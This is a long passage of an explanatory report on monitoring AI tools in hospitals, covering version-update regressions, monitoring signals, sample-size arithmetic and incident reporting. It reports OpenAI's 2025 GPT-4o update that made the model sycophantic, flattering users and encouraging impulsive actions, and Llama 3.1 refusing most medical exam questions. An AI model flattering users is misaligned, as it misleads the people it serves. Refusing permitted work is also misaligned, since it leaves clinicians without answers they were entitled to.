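Only their point about the direction of change holds up. An ageing sepsis model will probably get worse, whereas a language-model tool facing new patients could get worse, get better or stay the same. The passage of time alone is therefore a weak reason to suspect a problem with a scribe. A new clinic, template or version is a much better reason.

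### Better on average, worse on some cases

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), using tasks that included US medical licence questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved but GPT-3.5 declined. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

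After three months of updates, both models had therefore improved at some tasks and worsened at others. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, a common factor behind many of the changes. This matters for scribes because they depend on the vendor's standing instructions.

Average scores can hide such losses even within a single task. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new version gets 920 right, but the new version gets 30 cases wrong that the old version got right.

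| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Those 30 cases are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the cases that the old version got right, here 30/900, or 3.3%. The new version also corrected 50 of the old version's mistakes, so the total correct rose by 20.

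Most hospitals would accept this update, and they might be right to. But the 30 new errors may do more harm than 30 of the old ones. Doctors who have used a scribe for a year know where it tends to fail and check those parts of the note. They may have stopped checking the parts it has always got right, which is where negative flips occur. The 30 could also be more serious than the 50, for example if the new version spells drug names better but drops symptoms that patients mention late in the visit.

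Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to openly available models and counted negative flips, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and short computer programs, and none involved clinical work. On the main multiple-choice test, the new versions got wrong between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, but Gemma 2 got wrong 217 of the 880 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly.

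These rates are probably far higher than a hospital would see. The models were small, and some of the old versions' correct answers on a hard multiple-choice test must have been lucky guesses, which a new version would repeat only by chance. The old Qwen2.5 model answered 1,196 questions correctly on one set of school mathematics problems, and its successor got only 31 of those wrong (2.6%).

A vendor could try to identify the likely flips and send only those cases to a human reviewer or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large difference between the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. No single sign worked best on every kind of task. Confidence did well on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often with harder mathematics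 and code.

Confidence was also much worse at finding flips in realistic conditions. On the main multiple-choice test, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.85 when Sheng and Lu looked only at answers the old model had right, but nobody knows which answers those are in live use. When they included all the answers, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above chance.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three of the updates. This repairs some negative flips but loses correct answers that only the new model would have given. When they chose these cases using signals that compared the two versions, overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one update, stayed level in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third test had only 164 programming problems, so the gain was about three problems. Hospitals could rarely use the method because it needs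 measurements from inside the model that commercial developers don't provide.

### When a change of model meets old instructions

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers much newer commercial models. The models had to grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and match the grade a person had given. This task is not clinical either, but it closely resembles a model judge grading a hospital's notes.

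Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini while keeping the instructions fixed. With a simple set of instructions, agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a second set, which made the model answer a list of questions before grading, agreement rose slightly. A developer's better model can therefore make a vendor's product worse, because the vendor wrote its instructions for the old model.

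The paper reports a regression rate of 28.0% for the simple instructions and describes this as the share of the old model's correct grades that the new model lost. That can't be right, because a model that lost only 28% of them would still have been correct on at least 40% of the first collection, and GPT-5 Mini was correct on only 35.6%. The figure is consistent with that result if it is a share of all the cases, which would mean that the new model lost nearly half of the old model's correct grades.

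Smaller updates did much less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the flip rate under the simple instructions was 2.3%, and some of that may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that overall agreement barely moved, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured how often one version gave a different answer when asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a flip rate of 2% or 3% could be mostly randomness.

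Going back to the old version can introduce more errors than it removes. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost correct grades on 6.7% of cases, while moving back would lose them on 21.8%. If a hospital found serious negative flips after an update like this, rollback would restore the lost behaviour but bring back a larger number of old errors. The hospital might do better to keep the new version and ask the vendor to repair the particular failure.

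### Updates that went wrong at the developers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

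Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results were good and the users liked the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

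OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the effect to be subtle and did not actively announce the change. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This happened in ChatGPT, a consumer product, and a hospital tool set to use a specific dated version of the model would presumably not have been affected. But the same change in a hospital's chat tool could harm patients. A doctor who types that a patient's chest pain is surely reflux needs a tool that will mention the abnormal heart tracing in the record. According to OpenAI's account, the company also used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and the results did not directly block releases. It has since promised to treat hallucination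 as a reason to stop a launch.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a different kind of failure a few months later. Between August and early September 2025, users complained of poor or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs in the systems that served the models. In the worst hour, the problem affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It closed the incident five days later.

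A hospital would have struggled to notice this. The faults came and went, and most requests were unaffected, so a tester who reran a few dozen cases might well have found nothing. Anthropic itself took weeks to find them. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's technical report, Willison quotes its admission that its own evaluations had not captured the degradation. Privacy controls of the kind hospitals would normally insist on also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

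InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes, none of them to the model's weights, caused problems for different users of Claude Code, a programming tool, at different times in spring 2026. In one case, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make the tool less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the tool worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in quality. A scribe vendor that told its model to write shorter notes would be making a similar change.

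Outsiders sometimes find a change that no developer has explained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations, both run under the same model name. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by roughly the same ratio. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method might explain some of the reversal, but this is less likely because GPT-4o got about the same results both times. Although the change was an improvement, a hospital that had validated a tool in August would have had results for a model that behaved very differently by October.

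### Medical answers that changed

The evidence from medicine is thinner. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on the same 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Some changes moved towards the guidelines and others away from them. The investigators used the same guidelines both times, so new medical advice doesn't explain the answers that moved away.

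ChatGPT and Copilot each matched the guidelines in eight cases the first time and ten the second, a gain of two. But the paper also says that three of each tool's answers moved towards the guidelines and two moved away, which would be a gain of one. The paper compares only one set of answers from each date, so ordinary randomness may explain some of the changes.

Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) found a much larger change in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, which gave models 535 multiple-choice questions from Sweden's exam for doctors. The smallest Llama 3 model got 41.68% right, and its successor, Llama 3.1, got 6.36%. The newer model refused to answer 74.02% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional.

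The newer model also did poorly on the questions it attempted. If every refusal was marked wrong, it got only about a quarter of the other questions right, and each question had five options. Some of these errors may be due to the strict marking, which rejected answers in the wrong format. On Sheng and Lu's general tests, the same update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by about six points on average, so a vendor that relied on results like those would have expected an improvement.

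The larger Llama model shows the same pattern, but less extremely. Between the two versions, its score on the doctors' exam rose slightly, from 69.91% to 71.40%, but its score on 464 emergency-medicine questions fell from 74.35% to 62.93%. A hospital buying a tool for its emergency department would want to know about this drop.

Published studies often don't help a hospital trace such changes because they don't identify the model version. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of mental-health studies that pooled results for "GPT-4". That name covered several releases during the review's period, so the pooled figure may not describe any system a clinician could use. Under reporting guidelines, medical studies should now state the model's name, version and snapshot date. A hospital's own validation report should include them too.

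### What counts as a safety regression

A safety regression occurs when a change to a tool makes it lose behaviour that protects patients in the way the hospital uses it, such as giving an urgent warning or declining to invent a finding. A new version can be slower, wordier or worse at formatting without putting anyone at risk. An unchanged tool that recommends an outdated treatment may be just as dangerous as one that has regressed, but it is not a regression because no change to the tool caused the problem.

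The second condition is difficult to apply, as an increase in refusals shows. If a staff chat tool stops answering dosing questions, a nurse can see the refusal and look the dose up elsewhere. The tool is less useful, but it is less safe only if the nurse has no quick alternative. If the tool now refuses to state a dose that the record doesn't contain, it has improved. But suppose a patient tells the hospital's chatbot at night that her chest feels tight. If the old version would have told her to call an ambulance and the new one replies only that it can't give medical advice, that is a safety regression, even though a developer might record the change as extra caution.

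Shorter notes are harder to judge because average length doesn't show whether the tool left out small talk, which improves a note, or a patient's remark about her chest, which is a safety regression. Reviewers have to compare the old and new notes to check that important facts are still there.

The harm from removing a disclaimer depends largely on the information it contained. Few people will miss a standard line advising them to consult a professional, especially in a reply that a professional has already checked and signed. But if a summary no longer states that it covers only the last two years of records, a nurse may assume that a patient with no allergy listed has none. "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm" is an urgent warning, though a developer tidying up the output may mistake it for a disclaimer.

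An update can also contain a safety regression and still be safer overall. Suppose a new version of a scribe invents 40 fewer examination findings per thousand notes but omits three urgent warnings that the old version kept. Many clinicians would prefer the new version and could reasonably accept it. They should still count the three lost warnings separately and ask the vendor to restore them.

Testing for safety regressions requires someone to decide in advance which behaviours protect patients. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April update, but releases did not have to pass a test for it.

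## Routine monitoring and how large a change it can detect

Once a hospital has decided which behaviours protect patients, it still has to notice when a live tool loses one of them. Routine monitoring is the regular review of signals about how a tool is working. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests reviews every week or month, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. Reviewers then have to decide whether a bad month is random variation or a real change, and they often can't tell when they have few cases.

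The best signal would come from comparing every output with the right answer. As in a silent trial, though, the records supply the right answer for a sepsis alert but not for a visit note. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing systems, lists missing or delayed right answers among the field's main challenges. Hospitals therefore rely on less direct signals, including incident reports and the seven below.

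| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime and error logs | Outages, slow replies, broken data feeds | Fluent text with the wrong content |
| User ratings | Faults that users notice and care about | Faults that nobody noticed or had time to report |
| Share of text edited | A sudden change in how much work the drafts need | Errors left in the note; whether the edits fixed errors or style |
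| Sampled expert review | Unsupported claims and omissions, and how serious they are | Rare faults and small changes |
| Model-judge scores | Shifts across thousands of outputs | Errors that the judge can't recognise |
| Reruns of a reference set | What a new version does differently on known cases | Problems that no case in the set would trigger |
| Downstream outcomes | Harm or benefit to patients | The cause, and effects too small to move an average |

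### Signals that need no extra reading

Uptime is the share of time a tool is available. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* sets a benchmark of at least 99.5% for chatbots, which allows 3.6 hours offline in a 30-day month. But an AI scribe that omits every mention of chest pain can still have perfect uptime. The logs behind the figure can be more informative. For example, if the average amount of text sent to the model halves overnight, a retrieval step has probably broken, and the model may be writing summaries from half the record.

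Some vendors also report how much of each draft users change. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that doctors edit heavily or leave untouched. A rise in untouched notes is as ambiguous as a single unedited draft. An update that makes a scribe omit more could also leave that share unchanged, because doctors don't add facts they have forgotten. The hospital also depends on the vendor for the data, and UC Davis got note-level figures for only 960 of its 7,545 notes.

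Simple counts of use can mislead too. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 physicians at a large academic hospital answered 919 messages and chose the model's draft over a blank reply 58% of the time. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all replies, kept a large part of the suggested text. Signals like these are most useful for prompting someone to look more closely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation of monitoring for purchased radiology tools at two NHS sites, uses agreement between people and the tool as such a prompt.

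Downstream outcomes, such as readmissions and complaints, matter most to patients, but they respond slowly to changes in a tool and have many other causes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no change in patient satisfaction for the doctors in the pilot, although the scribe occasionally invented or omitted information. Tracking outcomes is also expensive. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) believes most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding for meaningful, comprehensive monitoring.

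### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford has published unusually full results for ChatEHR, which provides a chat window and automated tasks for patient records. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring framework, which covers system integrity, performance and impact. The plan for each tool states what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do.

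System integrity means that the software runs and gets its data. Shah and colleagues report that the team logs response times, the amount of text processed and error codes. Most chat replies arrived in under 20 seconds, but replies about the largest records took up to 50 seconds, mainly because the system had to assemble the record first. The team also periodically retrieves some of its reference patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies. This check can find a broken data feed or a change in how staff document care. Because it doesn't use the language model, it helps to distinguish such changes from a fault in the tool.

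Performance means the accuracy of the output. For some of the seven automated tasks, clinicians record whether they agree with the tool during their ordinary work. They agreed with 81% of its suggestions of patients for hospice care and 77.9% of its suggestions for a service that helps manage surgical patients. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the tool's purpose. For a third task, screening for infections after surgery, the target is only 10%, because the team designed the screen to miss as few infections as possible and accepts many false alarms.

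Clinicians' verdicts also go into the reference sets that the team reruns when a model changes. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist on the team, said in a 2025 talk that Stanford was using such tests to decide whether to move to the newly released GPT-5, since some of the older models it used would soon lose support. A separate monthly report compared hallucination rates across three models in use. GPT-4o mini had a far higher rate than the other two, and the report led to a recommendation to drop it.

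Impact means the tool does some good. Twenty percent of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice got a referral, and the surgical service saw half of its confirmed candidates. The team also tracks the cost of running the chat window, about $1,500 a month in model fees.

The chat window is harder to monitor for accuracy than the automated tasks because users can ask it anything. The team sorts the logged questions by type and checks the responses to the most common type, requests for summaries. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each short passage of a summary with up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record to judge whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact.

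| | Pilot (July 2025) | After launch (9 September to 1 December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Claims absent from the record | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claims that the record contradicts | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The second column, from a 10% sample of conversations, looks slightly better than the first, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If unsupported claims were spread across summaries at random, the averages would differ by this much about one time in eleven even with no real change. But the claims were clustered, which makes both averages less certain. In the pilot, 44% of summaries had at most one unsupported claim, whereas a random spread with an average of 2.49 would give only 29%, so other summaries must have had many. The users had also changed, from about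 150 in the pilot to more than 1,000 trained users. The safest reading is that the rate stayed roughly level.

The count may also miss some errors in a passage with several, because the judge explains each failed passage in one or two sentences and a second step counts only the faults in that explanation. The count excludes omissions. When people reviewed the pilot's errors, they mostly found events in the wrong order, wrong numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and wrongly inferred care plans.

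About 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of ratings were positive, even though the average summary had more than two unsupported claims. Either many of those claims were trivial or users missed them. Ratings were 77.3% positive when users phrased the request as a question, compared with 67.3% when they asked for a summary. The rating could therefore change because users word their requests differently, even if the tool stays the same.

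Most hospitals could copy only part of this. Stanford built the tool itself, so it has the logs, knows which version is running and can run stored cases at any time. A hospital that buys a finished scribe can still collect ratings and have people review notes, but it needs the vendor's help for nearly everything else.

### What happened to ratings after the pilot

In a month-long pilot at the university hospital in Brussels, physicians rated 47 of 815 replies from the hospital's chat assistant (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students across the hospital. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent 20,225 messages and rated less than 1% of the replies (190 ratings). Griot and colleagues think the pilot's rate was higher because its volunteers were keen and knew they were being studied. In ordinary work, busy clinicians had little reason to rate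 an answer that was good enough.

The ratings that did arrive were a poor guide to quality. The negative share rose from 47% in the pilot to 53% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Counting ratings could also miss errors. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had misreported the patient's eye operation.

Griot and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. Their hospital runs its model on its own server. Selected clinicians try each new version, and the hospital releases it to everyone else only if they approve. Like Stanford, the hospital can therefore check updates without relying on ratings.

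Feedback was just as sparse for a purchased scribe at UCSF, the University of California's health system in San Francisco. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians sent from within the app. Of 470 physicians, 55 sent comments, which covered 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.93%). Of these comments, 390 concerned safety, including 72 about medication errors such as wrong doses. If UCSF's scribe made serious errors as often as UC Davis's, roughly 2,700 of its drafts contained one.

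One physician wrote 151 of the comments. If that person went on leave, complaints would fall by about a third and the scribe would seem to have improved. Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that problems exist, and warn against taking a lack of comments to mean the scribe is safe, since doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

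### A judge that reads everything

A model judge can score every output, which is useful where users don't give feedback. But if a hospital changes the judge, the scores may change even though the tool has not. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used judges to monitor a purchased tool that flags bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The judges read radiologists' reports on 29,766 scans and decided whether each report described a bleed. The researchers then compared the tool's flags with those decisions.

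The tool scored 0.52 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.57 with a panel of nine models, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, even though the scans and flags were identical. A hospital that relies on a judge should therefore keep the judge on one version and, if the version has to change, score some old outputs with both versions. Two radiologists who read 1,726 of the reports found 236 (14%) too unclear or incomplete to say whether there was a bleed, so even a perfect judge would have had trouble with some of them.

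### Pooling signals by capability

Kellogg and colleagues propose combining sparse signals across tasks that use the same ability of the same model. In their example, a hospital uses one model to write hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Reviewers find missing information in all three, but too rarely to show a trend in any one. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital adds a step that shortens inputs, and all three tasks improve.

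The example is hypothetical. For daily use, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that model judges and other automated measures screen outputs often and cheaply, and that people read the flagged cases. They accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and that nobody has settled how often to check or what error rate should raise an alarm.

Pooling suits Stanford because it knows which model does each job. A hospital that buys a scribe from one company and a summarising tool from another may not know whether the two share a model. It could still pool them, but the tools could get worse at different times and for different reasons.

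### Vanderbilt's dashboard

Somebody has to see these signals and act on them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, built a dashboard called VAMOS to monitor AI tools across the organisation. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, followed by eight interviews about a working version. The chosen features include performance dashboards, summaries that expand to show more detail, and a page for each model.

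Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes how staff set acceptable bounds for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and how people respond to alerts. If a measure falls outside its bounds, they can investigate, notify the relevant teams, correct the model or pause it. Vanderbilt has made the software open source and is forming a group of health systems to use it. Peter Embi, who leads the work, hopes that a hospital with, for example, more Hispanic patients might notice a fault in a shared tool first and warn the others.

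Embi demonstrated the dashboard with a model that predicts readmissions. The hospital soon learns whether a patient has come back, so the dashboard can calculate the model's accuracy automatically, which it could not do for an AI scribe. Vanderbilt is developing a separate system for language models, V-CARES. It is meant to detect hallucinations, omissions and misaligned values in chatbots' answers, according to *V-CARES*, a project page from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency.

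Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt, worries more about whether people act on monitoring than about the software. In *Beyond Deployment*, an interview with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), Rose describes the risk of a dashboard that works well while "nobody's doing anything with it". IHI reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and someone from IT jointly responsible for each tool.

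### Control charts

A control chart gives staff a rule for setting the bounds on a dashboard. It plots a measure over time around its usual average, with limits that ordinary random variation should rarely cross.

Suppose the cardiology clinic reviews 50 randomly chosen notes a week, and its scribe normally makes a serious error in 5.3% of drafts, the rate at UC Davis. The standard error of a weekly result is the square root of 0.053 × 0.947 / 50, or 3.2 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the average, or 14.8%. That is 7.4 of the 50 notes, so the chart raises an alarm when reviewers find serious errors in eight or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs in about one week in 220, or about once every four years.

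An alarm threshold that gives so few false alarms is also slow to detect a real rise in errors. If an update doubled the error rate to 10.6%, only 15% of weeks would have the eight or more bad notes needed to trigger an alarm. The first alarm would take more than six weeks on average, and the clinic would have to wait ten weeks for an 80% chance of one. If the error rate rose to 8%, the average wait would be about 23 weeks. CUSUM charts, which add up small excesses from week to week, usually detect a modest but lasting rise sooner.

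The clinic also has to know its usual average. UC Davis's 356 rated notes are compatible with a true rate from 3.4% to 8.2%. If the clinic centered its chart on 5.3% but the true rate had been 8% all along, it would get a false alarm about every 23 weeks.

### How many notes a hospital has to read

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends using a hypothesis test to check a suspected decline, so that the decision to intervene depends less on personal impressions. The hospital first chooses two error rates. Significance of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly detect a change one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that if a change of the expected size has occurred, the test will detect it four times in five.

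If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, the number of notes to review before the change, and again after it, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a doubling from 5.3% to 10.6%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0502 + 0.0948) / 0.0028, or about 400 notes before and 400 after. For a rise to 8%, it gives about 1,300 on each side. The smaller rise needs more notes because it is about half as large and the formula divides by its square.

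Clinicians in Croxford and colleagues' study needed ten minutes for each summary. At ten minutes a note, 800 notes would take about 130 hours and 2,600 would take more than 430.

A small baseline sample can make some changes impossible to detect reliably. With UC Davis's 356 notes as its baseline, a hospital could detect a doubling of the rate by reviewing about 440 notes after the update. It could not reliably detect a rise to 8%, however many later notes it reviewed, because uncertainty about the old rate would limit its chance of detecting the rise to about 62%. It would have to review more of the old version's notes before the update.

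Like the interval for UC Davis, these calculations don't account for the similarity between notes by the same doctor. A hospital that reviews mostly family doctors' notes before an update and mostly surgeons' notes afterwards could mistake the difference between the two groups for a decline in the tool's performance. Sampling the same doctors both times removes much of this problem.

The formula also shows that pooling results from several tasks makes it easier to detect a fault in the model they share, but harder to detect a bad edit to one task's instructions. Suppose a hospital reviews 150 outputs from each of three tasks before an update and another 150 from each afterwards. If the error rate doubles in all three tasks, the test has a 40% chance of detecting the change in any one task and an 84% chance when the results are pooled. If the error rate doubles in only one task, including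 the two unaffected tasks lowers the chance of detection to about 20%, half the chance from testing the affected task alone.

Using a language model as the judge lowers the cost of review much more than it raises the number of notes needed. If the judge catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound notes, the hospital needs about 800 notes from each version to detect a doubling of the serious error rate, twice as many as with perfect reviewers. At the five cents per summary that Croxford and colleagues paid, those 1,600 judgements would cost $80. This calculation assumes the judge is equally good at spotting the new version's errors, but an update may well introduce a kind of error that the judge tends to miss.

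Detecting a change in patient outcomes takes far more visits. Suppose a fault puts a serious error into an additional one in 200 signed notes, and one in ten of those patients comes back within a month as a result. If 10% of patients come back anyway, the rate rises to 10.05%. Detecting that increase would take more than five million visits in each of the two groups being compared.

### A fault in three notes out of 10,000

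Some dangerous faults barely affect the overall error rate. If a fault appears in three in every 10,000 notes, a reviewer who reads n random notes has a 0.9997^n chance of missing it. A review of 356 notes would miss it about 90% of the time, and a reviewer would need to read about 10,000 notes to reduce that chance to 5%.

Reading 10,000 notes at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a clinician's working year. Finding one affected note also would not show that the update caused the fault, since the old version might have had it too.

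By the same arithmetic, if reviewers find no case of a fault in n notes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A hospital that reads 300 notes and finds none missing an urgent warning can be fairly confident only that fewer than one note in 100 is missing one. At 50,000 visits a year, up to 500 notes could still be missing an urgent warning.

A judge could do the first reading. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound notes, people would have to read about 500 of the 10,000 notes to find the two or three with the fault. That is about two weeks' work, but the estimate depends heavily on the judge, and the judges in Pakull and colleagues' audit varied widely.

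### Running the same cases again

With a fixed reference set, as with a parallel run, both versions process the same cases, so differences between visits can't distort the comparison.

How much this helps depends on how often the versions disagree. The last column below assumes that the new version fixes errors in 1% of cases and introduces enough new ones to reach the stated rate.

| Serious-error rate rises from 5.3% to | Separate samples: notes before, and again after | Reference set: cases run on both versions |
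|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 130 | 90 |
| 10.6% | 400 | 200 |
| 8.0% | 1,300 | 500 |
| 6.0% | 17,000 | 4,300 |

The saving in labour is larger than the table shows if reviewers graded the old version's output when they built the set, because they then only have to grade the new version's. Detecting a rise to 8% would take 500 new reviews, compared with 2,600 for separate samples. The advantage would shrink if the versions disagreed much more often than in this example, whether because of the update or through randomness.

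A reference set also lets a hospital look deliberately for rare faults. Suppose patients mention a new symptom as they are leaving in three of every 1,000 visits, and an update makes the scribe omit one in ten of those remarks. The fault affects three notes in 10,000, so 500 randomly chosen cases would have only a 14% chance of including one. If the clinic instead collects 29 visits with a late remark and runs only those through the updated scribe, it has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Random sampling would take about 10,000 notes to give the same chance, but the clinic can use the smaller set because someone has already anticipated the problem.

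A reference set doesn't cover problems nobody anticipated, and it becomes outdated as templates, drugs and patients change. A vendor that has seen the cases could also, deliberately or not, adjust its product to do well on them. A hospital therefore still needs to review some new, randomly chosen notes, even if that review can detect only large changes.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

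A hospital that tests a tool every month at 5% significance, using a new sample each time, has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. Repeatedly testing the same growing set of notes raises the risk less, because each test reuses the earlier notes, but five tests at 5% still give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

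A stricter threshold solves this but requires more notes. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm near 5% with 12 monthly tests, each test has to use a significance level of about 0.4%. Detecting a doubling then takes about 700 notes on each side instead of 400. Control charts already use a strict limit, but if each chart behaved like the clinic's, a hospital with ten tools and five charts per tool would still get a false alarm about once a month. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may reasonably stop investigating.

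A hospital that knows the date of an update can avoid some of this by planning one comparison, with enough notes from before and after the update, and using its routine charts only to detect large, unexpected changes. A clinic that reviews 50 notes a week collects 400 in eight weeks, so it would have a baseline for detecting a doubling before most updates arrived. Without the date, it would have to test for a change at every possible point, which would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

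## Incident reporting

Incident reporting can catch faults that are too rare for a reviewer's sample to find reliably. If a fault affects three notes out of 10,000, a pharmacist who happens to open one of them can report it the same day. This relies on people recognising the error, connecting it with the AI tool and telling somebody who can act. Investigators who have searched reporting systems for AI have found hardly any reports that name it as a cause of harm.

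### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which a tool's output harmed a patient or could have, including errors that someone caught in time. The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to handle these incidents like other patient safety events. Their examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update. This definition overlaps with several more familiar kinds of event.

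| Event | Example | Is it an AI incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine error | The doctor rewrites a clumsy sentence in the draft | No, because the sentence could not have harmed anyone |
| Software fault | The scribe goes offline and the doctor types the note | No, unless the fault also changed or lost text that somebody relied on |
| Complaint | A patient reads her note online and objects to its tone | Only if the note also contains an error that could harm her |
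| Medical-device report | A manufacturer tells the FDA that its product may have contributed to a serious injury | Yes, if an AI tool's output contributed, but the legal duty to report covers only regulated devices |

An error is an incident if it could have caused harm, even if the doctor corrected it. A doctor who deletes an invented instruction to start aspirin has had a near miss. If this rule were applied strictly, a health system that used a scribe for 50,000 visits a year would have to investigate about 2,650 drafts at UC Davis's rate of serious errors, more than a safety office could handle. A hospital could reasonably collect near misses through a one-click rating in the scribe and reserve full incident reports for errors that reach a signed note or a patient.

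Suppose the scribe adds heart failure to the diagnoses of the woman with diabetes, although nobody mentioned it during the visit, and her doctor signs the note. This is a documentation error because the record is wrong. It is also an AI incident, despite the doctor's signature, because the scribe produced the error and it could lead another doctor, for example, to withhold a diabetes drug that is unsafe in heart failure.

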